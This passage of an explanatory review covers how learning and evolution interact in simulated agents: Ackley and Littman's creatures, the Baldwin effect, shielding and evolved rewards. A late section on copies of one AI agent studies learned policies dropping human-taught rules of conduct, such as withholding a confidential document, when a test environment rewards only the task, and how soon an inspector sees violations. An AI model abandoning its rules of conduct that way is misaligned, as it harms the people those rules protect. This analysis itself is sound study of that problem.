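If the evaluation had fallen, the targets would have been 0 and 1. Ackley and Littman found it important to learn more slowly from punishment, and in their tests they used a tenth of the normal rate, which would lower the probability of going east only from 42% to about 41%. This caution is sensible, because a bad result rules out one direction and leaves three others. The method still pushes the network towards whichever of the three has the complementary code. Ackley and Littman acknowledge that this assumes slightly more than avoiding what just failed.

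The rule may update the weights several times for a single move. After a reward, the network draws another output for the same situation, and the rule keeps updating the weights until the rewarded output comes up again. In the example, there is a 53% chance of at least one more update. A rewarded move usually leads to many updates if the network rarely makes it, and to few if it is already a habit. After a punishment, the updates continue until the network produces a different output. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo cap the repeats at 20.

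A network can also apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Ackley and Littman tested this on puzzles, including one where the correct answer was all 1s if most of the input bits were 1s, and all 0s otherwise. They compared their network with a learner that stored a separate answer for every input. Each extra bit multiplied the network's learning time by about 1.6 and the other learner's by about 4.2. Storing separate answers was faster on very small puzzles, but the network became faster at around 6 bits. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's creatures have 28 inputs and will seldom see exactly the same scene twice, so separate answers would be of little use to them.

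Generalising helps only after a learner has had some success to generalise from. If only one of the possible outputs is right and nothing hints at which, a learner with 10 output bits needs at least 512 attempts on average to find it. An evaluation that gives higher scores to outputs closer to the right one can spare a creature much of that search.

### Why some evaluation has to be innate

The creatures learn how to act but not what counts as good. Batali and Grundy (1996) argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that no animal could learn everything about what counts as good. To learn an evaluation, an animal must be able to tell a better one from a worse one, which requires another evaluation. If it learned that one too, it would have needed yet another. This regress cannot go on forever, so at least one evaluation must be innate.

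This still leaves room for a lot of learning. People can learn to value money because it buys food. A temporal-difference learner acquires its whole value function from experience, using a reward that it did not learn. The regress argument shows that something has to be given in advance, but it doesn't show how much.

The argument also doesn't guarantee that the innate part is any good. A lineage has to evolve the tendency to enjoy what is good for it, because pleasure and pain, as Batali and Grundy point out, are not features of the physical environment. James Mark Baldwin, the psychologist who proposed in 1896 that learning could steer evolution, wrote of conditions that are "pleasure-giving and beneficial", as though the two always went together.

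Suppose a mutation makes a creature's evaluation rise when a carnivore is near. Each step towards the carnivore then counts as an improvement, so the creature learns to approach it. A better learner will do this sooner, and may die sooner than a creature that can't learn. Batali and Grundy note that such an animal is less likely to pass on its genes, including those behind the faulty evaluation. Selection can therefore remove the fault from the population over generations, but a creature born with it can't correct it.

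Batali and Grundy also think Ackley and Littman made the evaluation too easy to evolve. The evaluation network receives the creature's health and energy as inputs, and these largely determine which creatures die and which breed. If the starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative, about a quarter of random genomes already produce a network that rates higher health and higher energy as better.

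This is a fair criticism of how much the experiment shows, but those two inputs don't solve the whole problem. In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's version, every move uses energy. An evaluation based on energy alone would fall with each step until the creature ate, so the rule would punish steps towards a plant as well as steps away from it. To learn to approach plants, the creature needs an evaluation that rises when it sees one nearby. Its visual inputs don't mark plants as good or carnivores as bad, so evolution had to find that evaluation.

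In Batali and Grundy's own worlds, the agent gets no such readings. One world has 16 situations, numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, and each of the four actions flips one digit. A situation with two 1s adds 1 to fitness, one with three or four 1s subtracts 1, and the rest add nothing. The agent receives only the digits. In some of their simulations, populations evolved evaluations accurate enough for learning to improve fitness. These evaluations also contained systematic distortions, many of which made the agents' behaviour more adaptive.

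It may seem odd that a distorted evaluation could help, but the same world shows how it might if its agents used Ackley and Littman's rule. From 0011, every action leads somewhere worse. Flipping a 1 leads to a neutral situation and flipping a 0 leads to a harmful one. With a perfectly accurate evaluation, the rule would punish both moves, although the first is the best one available. Now consider this loop, which alternates between one and two 1s and so earns as much fitness as any behaviour can in the long run:

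0001 → 0011 → 0010 → 0110 → 0100 → 1100 → 1000 → 1001 → 0001

An accurate evaluation would reward only every other move around the loop. An evaluation that rose with every move except the return to 0001, where it dropped, would reward seven moves out of eight. It would misjudge fitness by rating some neutral situations above good ones, but it would teach the loop better. Later work on optimal rewards studied more generally which signal is best for a particular learner.

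### The Lamarckian experiment

Ackley and Littman reported that populations that both learned and evolved did better than those that did only one, even though no creature inherited what its parents had learned. In a separate experiment, they allowed such inheritance. Biologists associate the idea that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. The usual example is a giraffe that stretches its neck to reach high leaves and then has longer-necked offspring.

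Kelly says that Ackley and Littman used a computer with about 16,000 processors, each holding 64 individuals, or about a million in total. Each individual had a "gene" and a copy of it called the "body", which could change during its lifetime. In the Darwinian run, individuals passed on the original gene, while in the Lamarckian run they passed on the improved body. Kelly reports that the Lamarckian solutions were "almost twice as good".

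Rephael Tzadik, in a student seminar review of the 1994 paper *A Case for Lamarckian Evolution*, gives a more modest picture. The individuals were candidate answers to a mathematical puzzle, not creatures looking for food. The puzzle was to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. Individuals improved during their lives by hill-climbing, trying small changes and keeping those that helped. On a network of 320 points, the Lamarckian run found the perfect division after about 18,000 generations. The Darwinian run had not found it after 20,000 and did not look likely to. On a larger network of 768 points, the Lamarckian method failed to converge.

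Tzadik puts the difference in score after 10,000 generations at only about 1.5%. Both accounts may describe the same graph. He says that its vertical axis starts at 97,000 and that the Darwinian run scored about 98,500. A gap of 1.5% would put the Lamarckian run near 100,000 (he prints 1,000,000, presumably by mistake), twice as far above the bottom of the axis. The gap would hardly matter to someone who needs a good division rather than the perfect one, which only the Lamarckian run would provide.

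Passing on improvements directly can also make a population improve so quickly that it settles on a mediocre solution and never leaves it. To counter this, Ackley and Littman let individuals mate only within their own group of 64, and moved one member of each group to a nearby group every generation. Better solutions tended to appear along the borders between groups that had settled on different answers.

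Tzadik's main objection is that the puzzle avoided the hardest part of Lamarckian inheritance. For an animal to pass on a longer neck, some process in its body would have to identify which genetic changes would produce one. In the puzzle, gene and body were the same string of digits, so no such process was needed.

Lamarckian inheritance would be fairly easy to add for the creatures on the grid, because the genome lists the action network's starting weights directly. A parent could write its learned weights into the genome, and its offspring would be born knowing how to approach a plant. But learning never changes the evaluation network, which sets the creature's goals, so the goals could still change only through mutation, crossover and selection.

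## What evolved in the simulated populations

To test their algorithm, Ackley and Littman compared five kinds of population. One learned and evolved, one only learned, and one only evolved. A fourth acted on fixed random weights, and in the fifth the creatures walked at random. The measure was roughly how long a population lasted before its last member died, averaged over many runs. Mitchell and Forrest report that populations that both learned and evolved lasted longest, followed closely by those that only learned. Those that only evolved died out much sooner.

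A population of more successful creatures can still be more likely to die out. According to *Out of Control*, successful creatures in this world lived for 25,000 steps. Ackley's hand-edited creatures did even better, but in smaller populations, which are easier to wipe out. If each creature independently has a 50% chance of dying without offspring in a bad spell, a population of 5 has about a 3% chance of dying out, compared with about one in a million for a population of 20.

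### Rebuilding the comparison

Ackley and Littman's paper gives no confidence intervals or statistical tests, so it is hard to tell how reliable the ranking is. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each kind in their rebuilt world. A trial ended when every creature had died or after 2,000 steps.

| Population | Mean survival (steps) | 95% confidence interval | Median | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
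|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 | 1,060.3–1,090.6 | 888 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 | 1,000.6–1,028.6 | 844 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random weights | 905.4 | 894.5–916.3 | 799 | 3.3% |
| Random walk | 863.8 | 853.5–874.1 | 766 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 836.9 | 827.4–846.3 | 748 | 2.3% |

(The paper's prose, which its authors first drafted with ChatGPT, at one point lists learning only among the worst performers. The numbers contradict it.)

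Learning with evolution again came first and learning alone second, and differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But adding evolution to learning gained only 61 steps, about 6%.

The cap makes that lead look smaller than it was, because more of the populations that did both were still alive when the runs stopped at 2,000 steps. It also leaves evolution very little time, since 2,000 steps is less than a tenth of the long lifetimes that Ackley saw in the original world. The rebuilt experiment therefore mostly tests whether a population of beginners can get through its first few generations. It can't show how well evolution alone would do in a population that survived them.

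The original paper omits some settings, such as the learning rates, which also limits the comparison. If the gaps differ in size between the two experiments, nobody can tell whether the cap or the settings are responsible. The experiments agree on first and second place, which is more informative because it suggests that this part of the ranking doesn't depend on getting every setting right.

Learning alone did well even though evolution had not shaped the evaluation these creatures learned from. Some random evaluation networks rate health and energy correctly by chance, and a creature with one of these can learn to stop walking into walls, because each collision lowers its health. This supports Batali and Grundy's complaint about those two inputs.

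The result for evolution alone is stranger, because the evolving population died out sooner than one that wandered at random. The harm seems to come from something that evolution adds, rather than from the creatures' inability to learn. A creature that can't learn might keep walking into the same wall, while a random walker would soon turn away. But creatures with fixed random weights can't learn either, and they outlasted the random walkers.

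Mutation is one possible explanation. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and selection needs many generations to pick out the few that help. In a population that lasts about 840 steps, harmful mutations may do damage before selection can spread the helpful ones. Inheritance could also make the creatures so alike that one bad habit kills many of them at once. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo don't offer an explanation, but running the same trials without mutation would be a simple test of the first idea.

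Evolution alone did better when Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo built creatures that act on a short list of adjustable rules instead of a neural network. These creatures averaged 1,013.0 steps. There was no comparison population with fixed random rules, though, so the result may be due to the rules themselves rather than to evolution. With learning alone, the rule-based creatures averaged 1,149.1 steps, longer than the neural-network creatures that both learned and evolved. In these short runs, replacing the neural network with rules helped learning creatures more than adding evolution did.

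### The Baldwin effect

Learning can change what an animal's descendants inherit, even though the animal doesn't pass on what it learned. This is called the Baldwin effect. Suppose some animals can learn a behaviour that helps them survive. They leave more offspring, so the genes that help with learning it spread. If the behaviour stays useful for long enough, mutation and recombination may produce animals that are born with part of it and have less to learn. Eventually the whole behaviour may become innate.

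Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, tried to show how large the effect could be. Their organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, each present or absent, which gives $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. The network is useful only if every connection is right. Getting 19 right is worth no more than getting none, so evolution without learning can only try combinations at random.

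Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. A 1 means the connection is present, a 0 means it is absent, and a ? means the organism sets it by learning. For simplicity, we can assume that the right combination is twenty 1s. The organism learns by guessing. On each trial it sets all its ?s at random, and it stops if it finds the right combination.

Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, gives more of the settings. The population had 1,000 organisms, and each could make 1,000 guesses. At the start, half of the genes were ?s, a quarter were 1s and a quarter were 0s. There was no mutation, so new genomes came only from combining those of two parents. An organism that succeeded after $g$ guesses had a fitness of

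$$1 + \frac{19\,(1000 - g)}{1000}$$

while one that never succeeded had a fitness of 1.

An organism with even one 0 cannot succeed, however long it guesses. In the first generation, only about three organisms in 1,000 have no 0s, only 1s and ?s. The formula gives the following averages for organisms without 0s:

| Number of ?s | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
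| 15 | 3% | 1.29 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.87 |
| 5 | Almost certain | 19.39 |
| 1 | Almost certain | 19.96 |

An organism with ten 1s and ten ?s has only half the answer in its genes, but it will on average have several times as many offspring as one that fails. Selection can therefore favour it, and more of the ?s can become 1s in its descendants. As *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) puts it, learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

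In Hinton and Nowlan's simulations, evolution without learning never solved the problem. With learning, the population solved it after producing far fewer than $2^{20}$ organisms. This comparison counts organisms rather than guesses, and 1,000 organisms with 1,000 guesses each can make up to a million guesses in a single generation, almost as many as the $2^{20}$ possible combinations. Learning still saves time and energy if a guess takes much less of both than producing an organism. Hinton and Nowlan argue that it does, and that a guess can help the search almost as much as a new organism.

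Learning also helps a population keep the solution once it has found it. When an organism with all twenty 1s mates with one that has only some of them, their offspring will probably be missing a few. Without learning, these offspring are no fitter than any other organism that lacks the full set, and a successful organism has on average fewer than one successful child. With learning, offspring whose missing genes are ?s can fill the gaps by guessing. Hinton and Nowlan found that this raises the average above one, so the solution can spread.

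The last few ?s may persist for a long time because removing them adds little fitness. In the table, going from ten ?s to five more than doubles an organism's fitness, but going from five to one adds only 3%. Mitchell and Forrest note more generally that if a trait is too easy to learn, there is little pressure for it to become innate. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes evolved networks that initially performed like an unoptimised baseline but improved rapidly with fine-tuning.

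Hinton and Nowlan deliberately chose an extreme example, and they concede that the Baldwin effect matters only where the search would be hard for evolution alone. If each correct connection brought some benefit by itself, selection could build up the network without learning. The effect also requires the right answer to stay the same for many generations. Independent random guesses are a poor model of learning, since a real learner builds on earlier attempts. Belew regards the guessing as a lower bound on what more realistic learning could do.

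The organism must also be able to recognise the right combination when it finds it. Hinton and Nowlan point out that this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can start. In a footnote, they suggest that some traits that are now innate may once have been goals of an organism's ancestors.

### From valuing food to approaching it

Ackley and Littman could look for this kind of change directly, because their creatures' genomes store goals and initial behaviour separately. They examined the genes that affect how highly the evaluation network rates being near food, and those that affect whether a newborn's action network makes it approach food.

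How much a gene varies across a population suggests how much it matters. Selection removes mutations that leave their carriers with fewer offspring, so a gene where most mutations do this stays much the same across the population. Mutations that make no difference to the number of offspring accumulate at random, which biologists call drift.

According to Mitchell and Forrest, the genes for valuing food varied little in early generations, while the genes for approaching it varied more. Newborns did not know how to reach food, so they had to learn, and a creature that didn't value food would have learned the wrong thing. Later the pattern reversed, as the genes for approaching food became more uniform and the genes for valuing it became more varied. Creatures that walked towards food from birth no longer had to learn to do so, so they had less need to value it. Ackley and Littman interpreted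 this as a version of the Baldwin effect.

The uniformity of the two sets of genes changed in opposite directions, which favours Ackley and Littman's interpretation over common ancestry. Common ancestry can also make genes uniform, whether or not they matter, but it should have made both sets more uniform together. Mitchell and Forrest cautioned in 1993 that nobody had fully analysed the effect or determined its strength.

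In this account, selection preserved the inherited goal only while it improved behaviour. The later creatures headed for plants, but some of them may have had evaluation networks that rated food as worthless or even bad, so an observer could not safely infer from this behaviour that they valued food.

A drifting evaluation can do harm because it keeps training the action network throughout a creature's life. Suppose a creature approaches plants from birth, but its evaluation falls when it gets near one. Each approach then counts as a failure, and the learning rule makes the next one slightly less likely. If the inborn tendency is strong and the creature learns slowly from punishment, it may eat and breed several times before learning spoils its behaviour. Its offspring will inherit the faulty evaluation along with the good starting behaviour.

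Ackley and Littman called this effect "shielding". Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo define it as a well-adapted, hard-wired action network protecting a maladapted learning network from selection. The evolved behaviour is good enough that selection does little to remove faults in the evaluation.

Ackley and Littman observed these effects when they ran one well-adapted population far beyond their original time limit. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo put the timescale at more than three million steps, or 1,500 times the length of their own longest trials. Ackley and Littman linked the population's long survival to the Baldwin effect and its eventual extinction to shielding.

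Shielding could endanger a population. As faults build up in the evaluation, creatures depend more and more on the behaviour they are born with. If food then becomes scarce or carnivores become more common, they may need to learn something new, and their faulty evaluations will lead them to learn the wrong thing. They also can't easily evolve to stop learning, because the genome has no gene for the learning rate, and the rule uses only the sign of each change in evaluation, so a faint bad signal does as much damage as a strong one. But this was a single population, so its history can't show how often shielding leads to extinction.

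### When learning speeds up evolution and when it slows it down

Learning made evolution possible in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, but it can also weaken selection. Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, give a condition that determines which effect to expect. They describe a genotype by a single number $x$, which might be the strength of a creature's inborn tendency to approach food. Let $f(x)$ be its fitness without learning and $f_l(x)$ its fitness with learning. The gain function is the ratio

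$$g(x) = \frac{f_l(x)}{f(x)}$$

Suppose higher values of $x$ are better. If $g$ rises with $x$, creatures with better genes gain proportionally more from learning, and learning speeds up evolution. If $g$ falls as $x$ rises, learning slows evolution. If $g$ is constant, learning doesn't change the speed of evolution. Paenke and colleagues measure this speed by how far the population's average genotype moves towards the best one in a generation.

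Take two creatures with genotypes 1 and 2 and, without learning, fitnesses of 1 and 2. The average genotype is 1.5. If each has offspring in proportion to its fitness, the average in the next generation is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 2}{1 + 2} \approx 1.67$$

Now suppose learning adds 1 to the fitness of each, making them 2 and 3. The next average is only 1.6, so evolution has slowed, because the same gain doubled the weaker creature's fitness but raised the stronger one's by only half. If learning had doubled the fitness of both, the average would still have been 1.67. If it had doubled only the stronger creature's fitness, the average would have been 1.8.

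The proof assumes that the number of offspring is proportional to fitness and that mutation has no preferred direction. It also assumes that fitness and gain each rise or fall steadily across the range of genotypes in the population, so it doesn't cover populations spread across several fitness peaks.

Hinton and Nowlan's problem has a rising gain function, because learning doesn't help an organism with a wrong gene but greatly helps one that is nearly right. Paenke and colleagues contrast this with a model by Papaj in which insects have to adapt to a new host plant. Each insect is born with a response to the plant between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal, and learning moves the response towards 1 throughout its life. An insect's fitness depends on its average response.

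Without learning, an insect born with a response of 0.5 has a fitness of 0.75, almost four times the 0.19 of an insect born at 0.1. With 100 learning trials at one of the learning rates Paenke and colleagues use, their fitnesses rise to about 0.99 and 0.98. The insect with the better genes still does better, but by less than 2%, so selection favours those genes only weakly. Biologists call this the hiding effect, because learning hides the difference between good and bad genes. Shielding is the reverse, with good inborn behaviour hiding bad goals.

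Keesing and Stork, in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, simulated networks that had to recognise patterns. Evolution was fastest with an intermediate amount of learning and slow with none or too much. This would be expected if a little learning helps mainly the networks already close to a solution, while a lot of learning lets them all catch up. Marriott and Chebib (2014), in *The Effect of Social Learning on Individual Learning and Evolution*, found that selection for learning can also suppress selection for reproduction or greater fitness.

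The gain function compares the speed of evolution over one generation, so it ignores the possibility that a population without learning will soon go extinct. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that had to maintain their energy, and found that learning hid bad genes from selection but also kept poorly adapted agents alive in conditions where evolution alone led to extinction. If learning halves the speed of evolution but lets a population last ten times as many generations, the population can still evolve five times as far.

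## Using survival and reproduction as the reward

Learning can keep a population alive, but with the wrong reward it can also stop the population from breeding. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben put 500 agents on a grid with 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. Eating a poisonous plant drained twice the energy that an edible one supplied. Agents could choose whether to mate, and each parent gave a third of its energy to the child.

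Agents died when they ran out of energy, and at first the reward for each action was the energy it gained or lost. Mating usually used more energy than any other action, so the agents learned to avoid it. They reproduced about once every 3,000 steps, but their average age was 1,000 steps. The population had almost disappeared by step 15,000, though without learning it died out after about 1,000 steps. The remaining matings came from random exploration and from agents that hadn't yet learned how much energy mating used.

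Griffioen and Smit's team then gave mating a fixed reward, however much energy it used. They compare this reward to an orgasm. Even a reward of zero was enough for the population to survive, because every other action except eating had a negative reward. With larger rewards, the agents mated more and improved faster at choosing edible plants.

The energy reward failed because it measured energy, which reproduction requires and uses up. According to *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016), almost all earlier studies of survival relied on hand-written rewards that didn't guarantee survival behaviour. A designer could instead reward reproductive success directly, or let the reward evolve.

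### Counting copies of genes

An agent rewarded only for its own offspring has no reason to help a sibling, even though the sibling carries many of the same genes. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* proposes a reward that counts those genes wherever they are. If $k_{ij}$ is the fraction of genes that agents $i$ and $j$ share, agent $i$ receives at each step

$$r_i = \sum_j k_{ij}$$

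where the sum covers every living agent, including $i$ itself. An agent with one living clone and two relatives that share half its genes receives $1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3$.

When an agent dies, it receives a final reward equal to the discounted sum of the future rewards its surviving relatives would have earned it. If the same three relatives stayed alive indefinitely, this would come to $2/(1 - 0.9) = 20$ at a discount rate of 0.9. An agent can therefore gain by dying if its death leaves the family better off. In practice, the program estimates the final reward from the surviving relatives' value functions. An animal could not receive such a reward, because someone has to compare its genes with those of every other individual alive.

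The main test took place on a grid with five families, each with its own policy. Agents gathered food, ate one unit per step and could attack their neighbours, and a killer took half of its victim's food. The families went through four stages:

1. They learned to survive, and attacked everyone they met.
2. They gathered enough food to breed. Relatives now met more often, and violence within families reached its peak.
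3. They learned to spare their relatives. Each agent could observe how closely related its neighbours were, so it only had to learn to use this information.
4. Old, infertile agents let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their food.

To find out whether the cannibalism helped, the researchers blocked attacks within one family. This made the family smaller in the long run in the fourth stage, but larger in earlier stages. The old agents' sacrifice therefore benefited their genes, although nobody had rewarded it specifically. The genomes in this world never mutated and did not encode behaviour, so learning produced all the adaptation that evolution would produce in nature.

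These families also quickly drove families trained with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy, to extinction. But CMA-ES wasn't designed for opponents that keep changing, so this result is weak evidence about evolutionary methods in general.

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, studied relatedness in a much simpler setting, the prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates loses $c$ and gives the other player $b$. Each player's inclusive reward is its own payoff plus $h$ times the other's, where $h$ is the fraction of genes they share. Cooperating changes this reward by $hb - c$, so it increases the reward when $hb > c$, a condition biologists call Hamilton's rule. If $c = 1$ and $b = 2$, an agent should cooperate with anyone who shares more than half its genes.

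In one experiment, 64 agents with different genomes all played against one another. They could recognise individual opponents but not see their genes. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose relatedness was above the threshold. Without the inclusive reward, they all defected. The threshold follows from the reward, so the result mainly confirms that simple learners can find it. In a second experiment, the agents could not tell opponents apart. Cooperation was more common when they played mostly within groups of identical relatives, because a policy of helping everyone then mostly helped kin.

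For worlds with births and deaths, Rosseau and colleagues define three more rewards. Suppose an agent has two living clones and two relatives that are identical to each other and each share half its genes. Then another clone is born.

| Reward | What it counts, weighted by shared genes | Before the birth | At the birth | One step later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity | Each different living genome, once | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
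| Replication | Births minus deaths | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Combined | Every living agent | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Under the longevity reward, another copy is useful only if it makes the genome less likely to die out. The replication reward adds an amount for each birth and subtracts it at the death, so without discounting, a temporary increase in the family's size produces no net reward. The combined reward adds an amount for every step that each relative is alive, much like the reward tested on the five families. Rosseau and colleagues leave all three to future experiments, so there are no results to compare.

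### Letting the reward evolve

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, left the choice of reward to birth and death. As in Ackley and Littman's simulation, agents inherited an evaluation and had to learn their behaviour, but here the evaluation depended on just two inherited numbers:

$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\, n_t + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}\, |a_t|$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of food items the agent eats at step $t$, and $|a_t|$ is how hard it drives its motors. Eating adds energy and moving uses it. Agents with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Each child gets its parent's two weights with small random changes, but starts with a random neural network and learns from scratch.

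All the weights began near zero, so eating initially brought almost no reward. After 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was positive in all five runs, usually above 4 on a scale from −10 to 10. The movement weight was slightly negative in three runs, as one would expect if fatigue saves energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for moving helps newborns explore before they find any food, although it makes experienced foragers waste energy.

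The result depended on the environment. When the food supply kept moving from corner to corner, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs. In a smaller world with the same food supply, agents lived about twenty times as long on average. The weights changed little there, probably because even agents with poor reward functions could eat enough to breed.

Kanagawa and Doya also added poisonous food with its own reward weight. Eating it reduced an agent's energy, yet in most runs the agents evolved to find it rewarding. Up to 120 items of ordinary food were available, compared with 40 of poison, and a poisonous item took away less energy than an ordinary one supplied. An agent that ate both in those proportions would still gain energy overall, which may be why selection did so little to correct this.

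In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), Kanagawa and Doya added predators and let prey inherit a reward for seeing them. In many cases this reward became negative, which they interpret as fear. But in one run the prey split into two lineages. One evolved to find other prey rewarding and gathered in larger groups, though most of its members also found predators rewarding. The other kept apart and turned away from predators more sharply. The two lineages coexisted for millions of steps before the second became more numerous. Selection can evidently support quite different rewards in the same world, at least for a long time.

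### Why the highest average can lose

If the reward is the number of offspring, an ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the average number. But when that number depends partly on luck, selection doesn't always favour the behaviour with the highest average.

Suppose each individual lives for one season. Safe behaviour gives 2 offspring every season. Risky behaviour gives 5 in a good season and an average of 0.5 in a bad one. Good and bad seasons are equally likely, and everyone experiences the same season.

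| Lineage | Growth in a good season | Growth in a bad season | Average | Long-run growth per season | Size after 10 good and 10 bad seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.05 million |
| One third risky | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.12 | 3.4 million |
| All risky | 5 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.58 | 9,500 |

(The last column assumes that each lineage starts with one individual's worth of offspring, ignoring fractions.)

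The risky lineage has the highest average but grows most slowly. Population sizes multiply from season to season, so one good and one bad season multiply the risky lineage by $5 \times 0.5 = 2.5$ and the safe one by $2 \times 2 = 4$. The long-run growth factor per season is the square root of each product. The risky lineage has the highest average because it becomes enormous in rare histories with many good seasons.

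If a share $f$ of a lineage takes the risk, two such seasons multiply it by

$$(2 + 3f)(2 - 1.5f) = 4 + 3f - 4.5f^2$$

which is largest when $f = 1/3$. A gene could produce this mixture by making each carrier take the risk with a probability of one third.

The mixture is best because neither behaviour gives an individual a larger share of the next generation on average. With one third taking the risk, a risk-taker has 5 offspring in a good season, when the lineage's average is 3, and 0.5 in a bad season, when it is 1.5. The ratio of a risk-taker's offspring to the lineage's average is therefore 5/3 in good seasons and 1/3 in bad ones, which averages exactly 1. The ratio for safe behaviour also averages 1. If fewer than a third took the risk, the lineage's average in good seasons would be lower, so a risk-taker's 5 offspring would be a larger multiple of it. This gain would outweigh the risk-taker's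 slightly lower ratio in bad seasons.

All this depends on all individuals sharing the same good or bad seasons. If each individual's luck were independent, a large risky lineage would have about as many lucky members as unlucky ones every season. It would multiply by about 2.75 each season and outgrow the others.

A learner that receives a reward of 1 per offspring would always take the risk, which is the worst of the three options when luck is shared. For future work, *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* suggests rewarding growth instead, through

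$$\log \frac{r_t}{r_{t-1}}$$

where $r_t$ is the weighted count of living relatives. Logarithms add up where population sizes multiply, so the total reward tracks long-run growth. In the example, the average logarithm of the growth factor is 0.75 for the mixture, 0.69 for the safe lineage and 0.46 for the risky one, which is the order in which selection ranks them. The proposal takes its name, the Kelly reward, from John Kelly's rule for how much of one's wealth to bet.

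### Copies of one AI agent

In 2011 Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo published a general model of how shared risk can favour mixed behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies this model to a population of copies of one AI agent. Each copy can either complete its task or follow a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to send or withhold a confidential document. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that chose it each produce $m$ new copies, and the others produce none.

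If the environment rewards the task with probability $p$ and a share $f$ of the copies choose it, the average logarithm of growth is

$$\log m + p \log f + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

The population grows fastest when $f = p$. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the rest. A copy that always chooses the task has an 80% chance of success, the highest possible for an individual. But if all the copies do this, the population disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct, which happens after five generations on average. In the fastest-growing population, 80% of copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct. Each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time, because $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$.

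The exact match between $f$ and $p$ depends on the wrong choice leaving no copies. The two differ in the seasonal example, where half the seasons are good but the best share of risk-takers is a third. The match also depends on the copies sharing an outcome. Brennan and colleagues calculate that if they do so only half the time, the best share for the task rises from 80% to 88%, and if every customer judges one copy independently, it rises to 100%. Their argument for mixed behaviour therefore applies best to events that affect all copies at once, such as a regulator's decision about the whole model.

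Brennan and colleagues compare three kinds of policy. A task-only policy always completes the task. A fixed linear policy gives task and conduct constant weights, so a valuable enough task eventually outweighs any rule to which it is opposed. A learned policy counts how often people have rewarded the task in each situation. With the simplest starting assumptions, after $n$ encounters, $k$ of which rewarded the task, it chooses the task with probability

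$$\frac{1 + k}{2 + n}$$

After ten encounters in which people always rewarded conduct, that is one in twelve.

The simulations covered 144 situations, and in 60 of them people never rewarded the task. The task-only population lasted 1.6 generations on average. Even with the best possible weights, the fixed linear policy fell behind the ideal by about 7% per generation. The learned policy did worse at first but overtook the fixed one after about 1,260 generations. By generation 20,000, it was falling behind the ideal by only about 0.5% per generation.

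The learned policy can lose the conduct it acquired from people when it enters a test environment that rewards only the task. After 100 encounters in which people rewarded conduct, it takes another 100 in the test environment before half the copies choose the task, but an inspector who checks one random copy at each encounter will probably see a violation within 12. After 1,000 encounters with people, it takes another 1,000 before half the copies choose the task, and the inspector will probably see a violation within 37. More experience with people therefore delays a complete reversal much more than it delays the first violation. If the learner gives extra weight to recent events, even unlimited earlier experience may protect it only briefly.

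These results describe a learner that explicitly counts rewards. Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks, whose behaviour suggested that the training target and memory matter. They caution that this doesn't show that the same mechanisms operate in deployed language models, and acknowledge that selection moves agents towards whatever the environment rewards, including bad conduct. Even when the rewards are sound, a designer may not want matching. If people reward the task 80% of the time because of a detail the agent can't see, showing the agent that detail would be better than having a random 20% of the copies choose conduct.

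### Feedback that arrives late and seldom

Rewarding births would have given the two foragers few rewards to learn from, and the same is true of the agents in Kanagawa and Doya's first world. The population there stayed roughly constant, so agents had about one offspring each on average. An average life lasted 6,310 steps, during which an agent ate about six times and updated its policy about six times. With a reward of 1 per birth, most of these updates would have no birth to learn from, whereas a reward for movement arrives at every step. Kanagawa and Doya argue that prey need an innate fear of predators, because an individual can't learn from its own death.

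Long-run growth takes even longer to measure. In the example with good and bad seasons, the all-risky lineage has a 50% chance of being larger than the all-safe one after three seasons, but only a 13% chance after twenty. A learner that judged the two behaviours by the first few seasons would often choose the wrong one.

Designers can use a substitute that gives earlier feedback. In the world with five families, a family that gathered too little food took time to starve, so the count of living relatives didn't drop right away. For some runs, the researchers therefore rewarded each agent for the food that it and its relatives had just collected. The families went through the same four stages but learned faster and more steadily.

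That substitute closely resembles the energy reward that led Griffioen's agents to stop mating. It worked for the five families because their fertile agents bred automatically once they had enough food and an empty space beside them, whereas Griffioen's agents had to choose to mate and spend energy on it. A reward for food can stand in for reproduction when the environment's rules make well-fed agents breed, but not when an agent can get more reward by keeping the food and never breeding.

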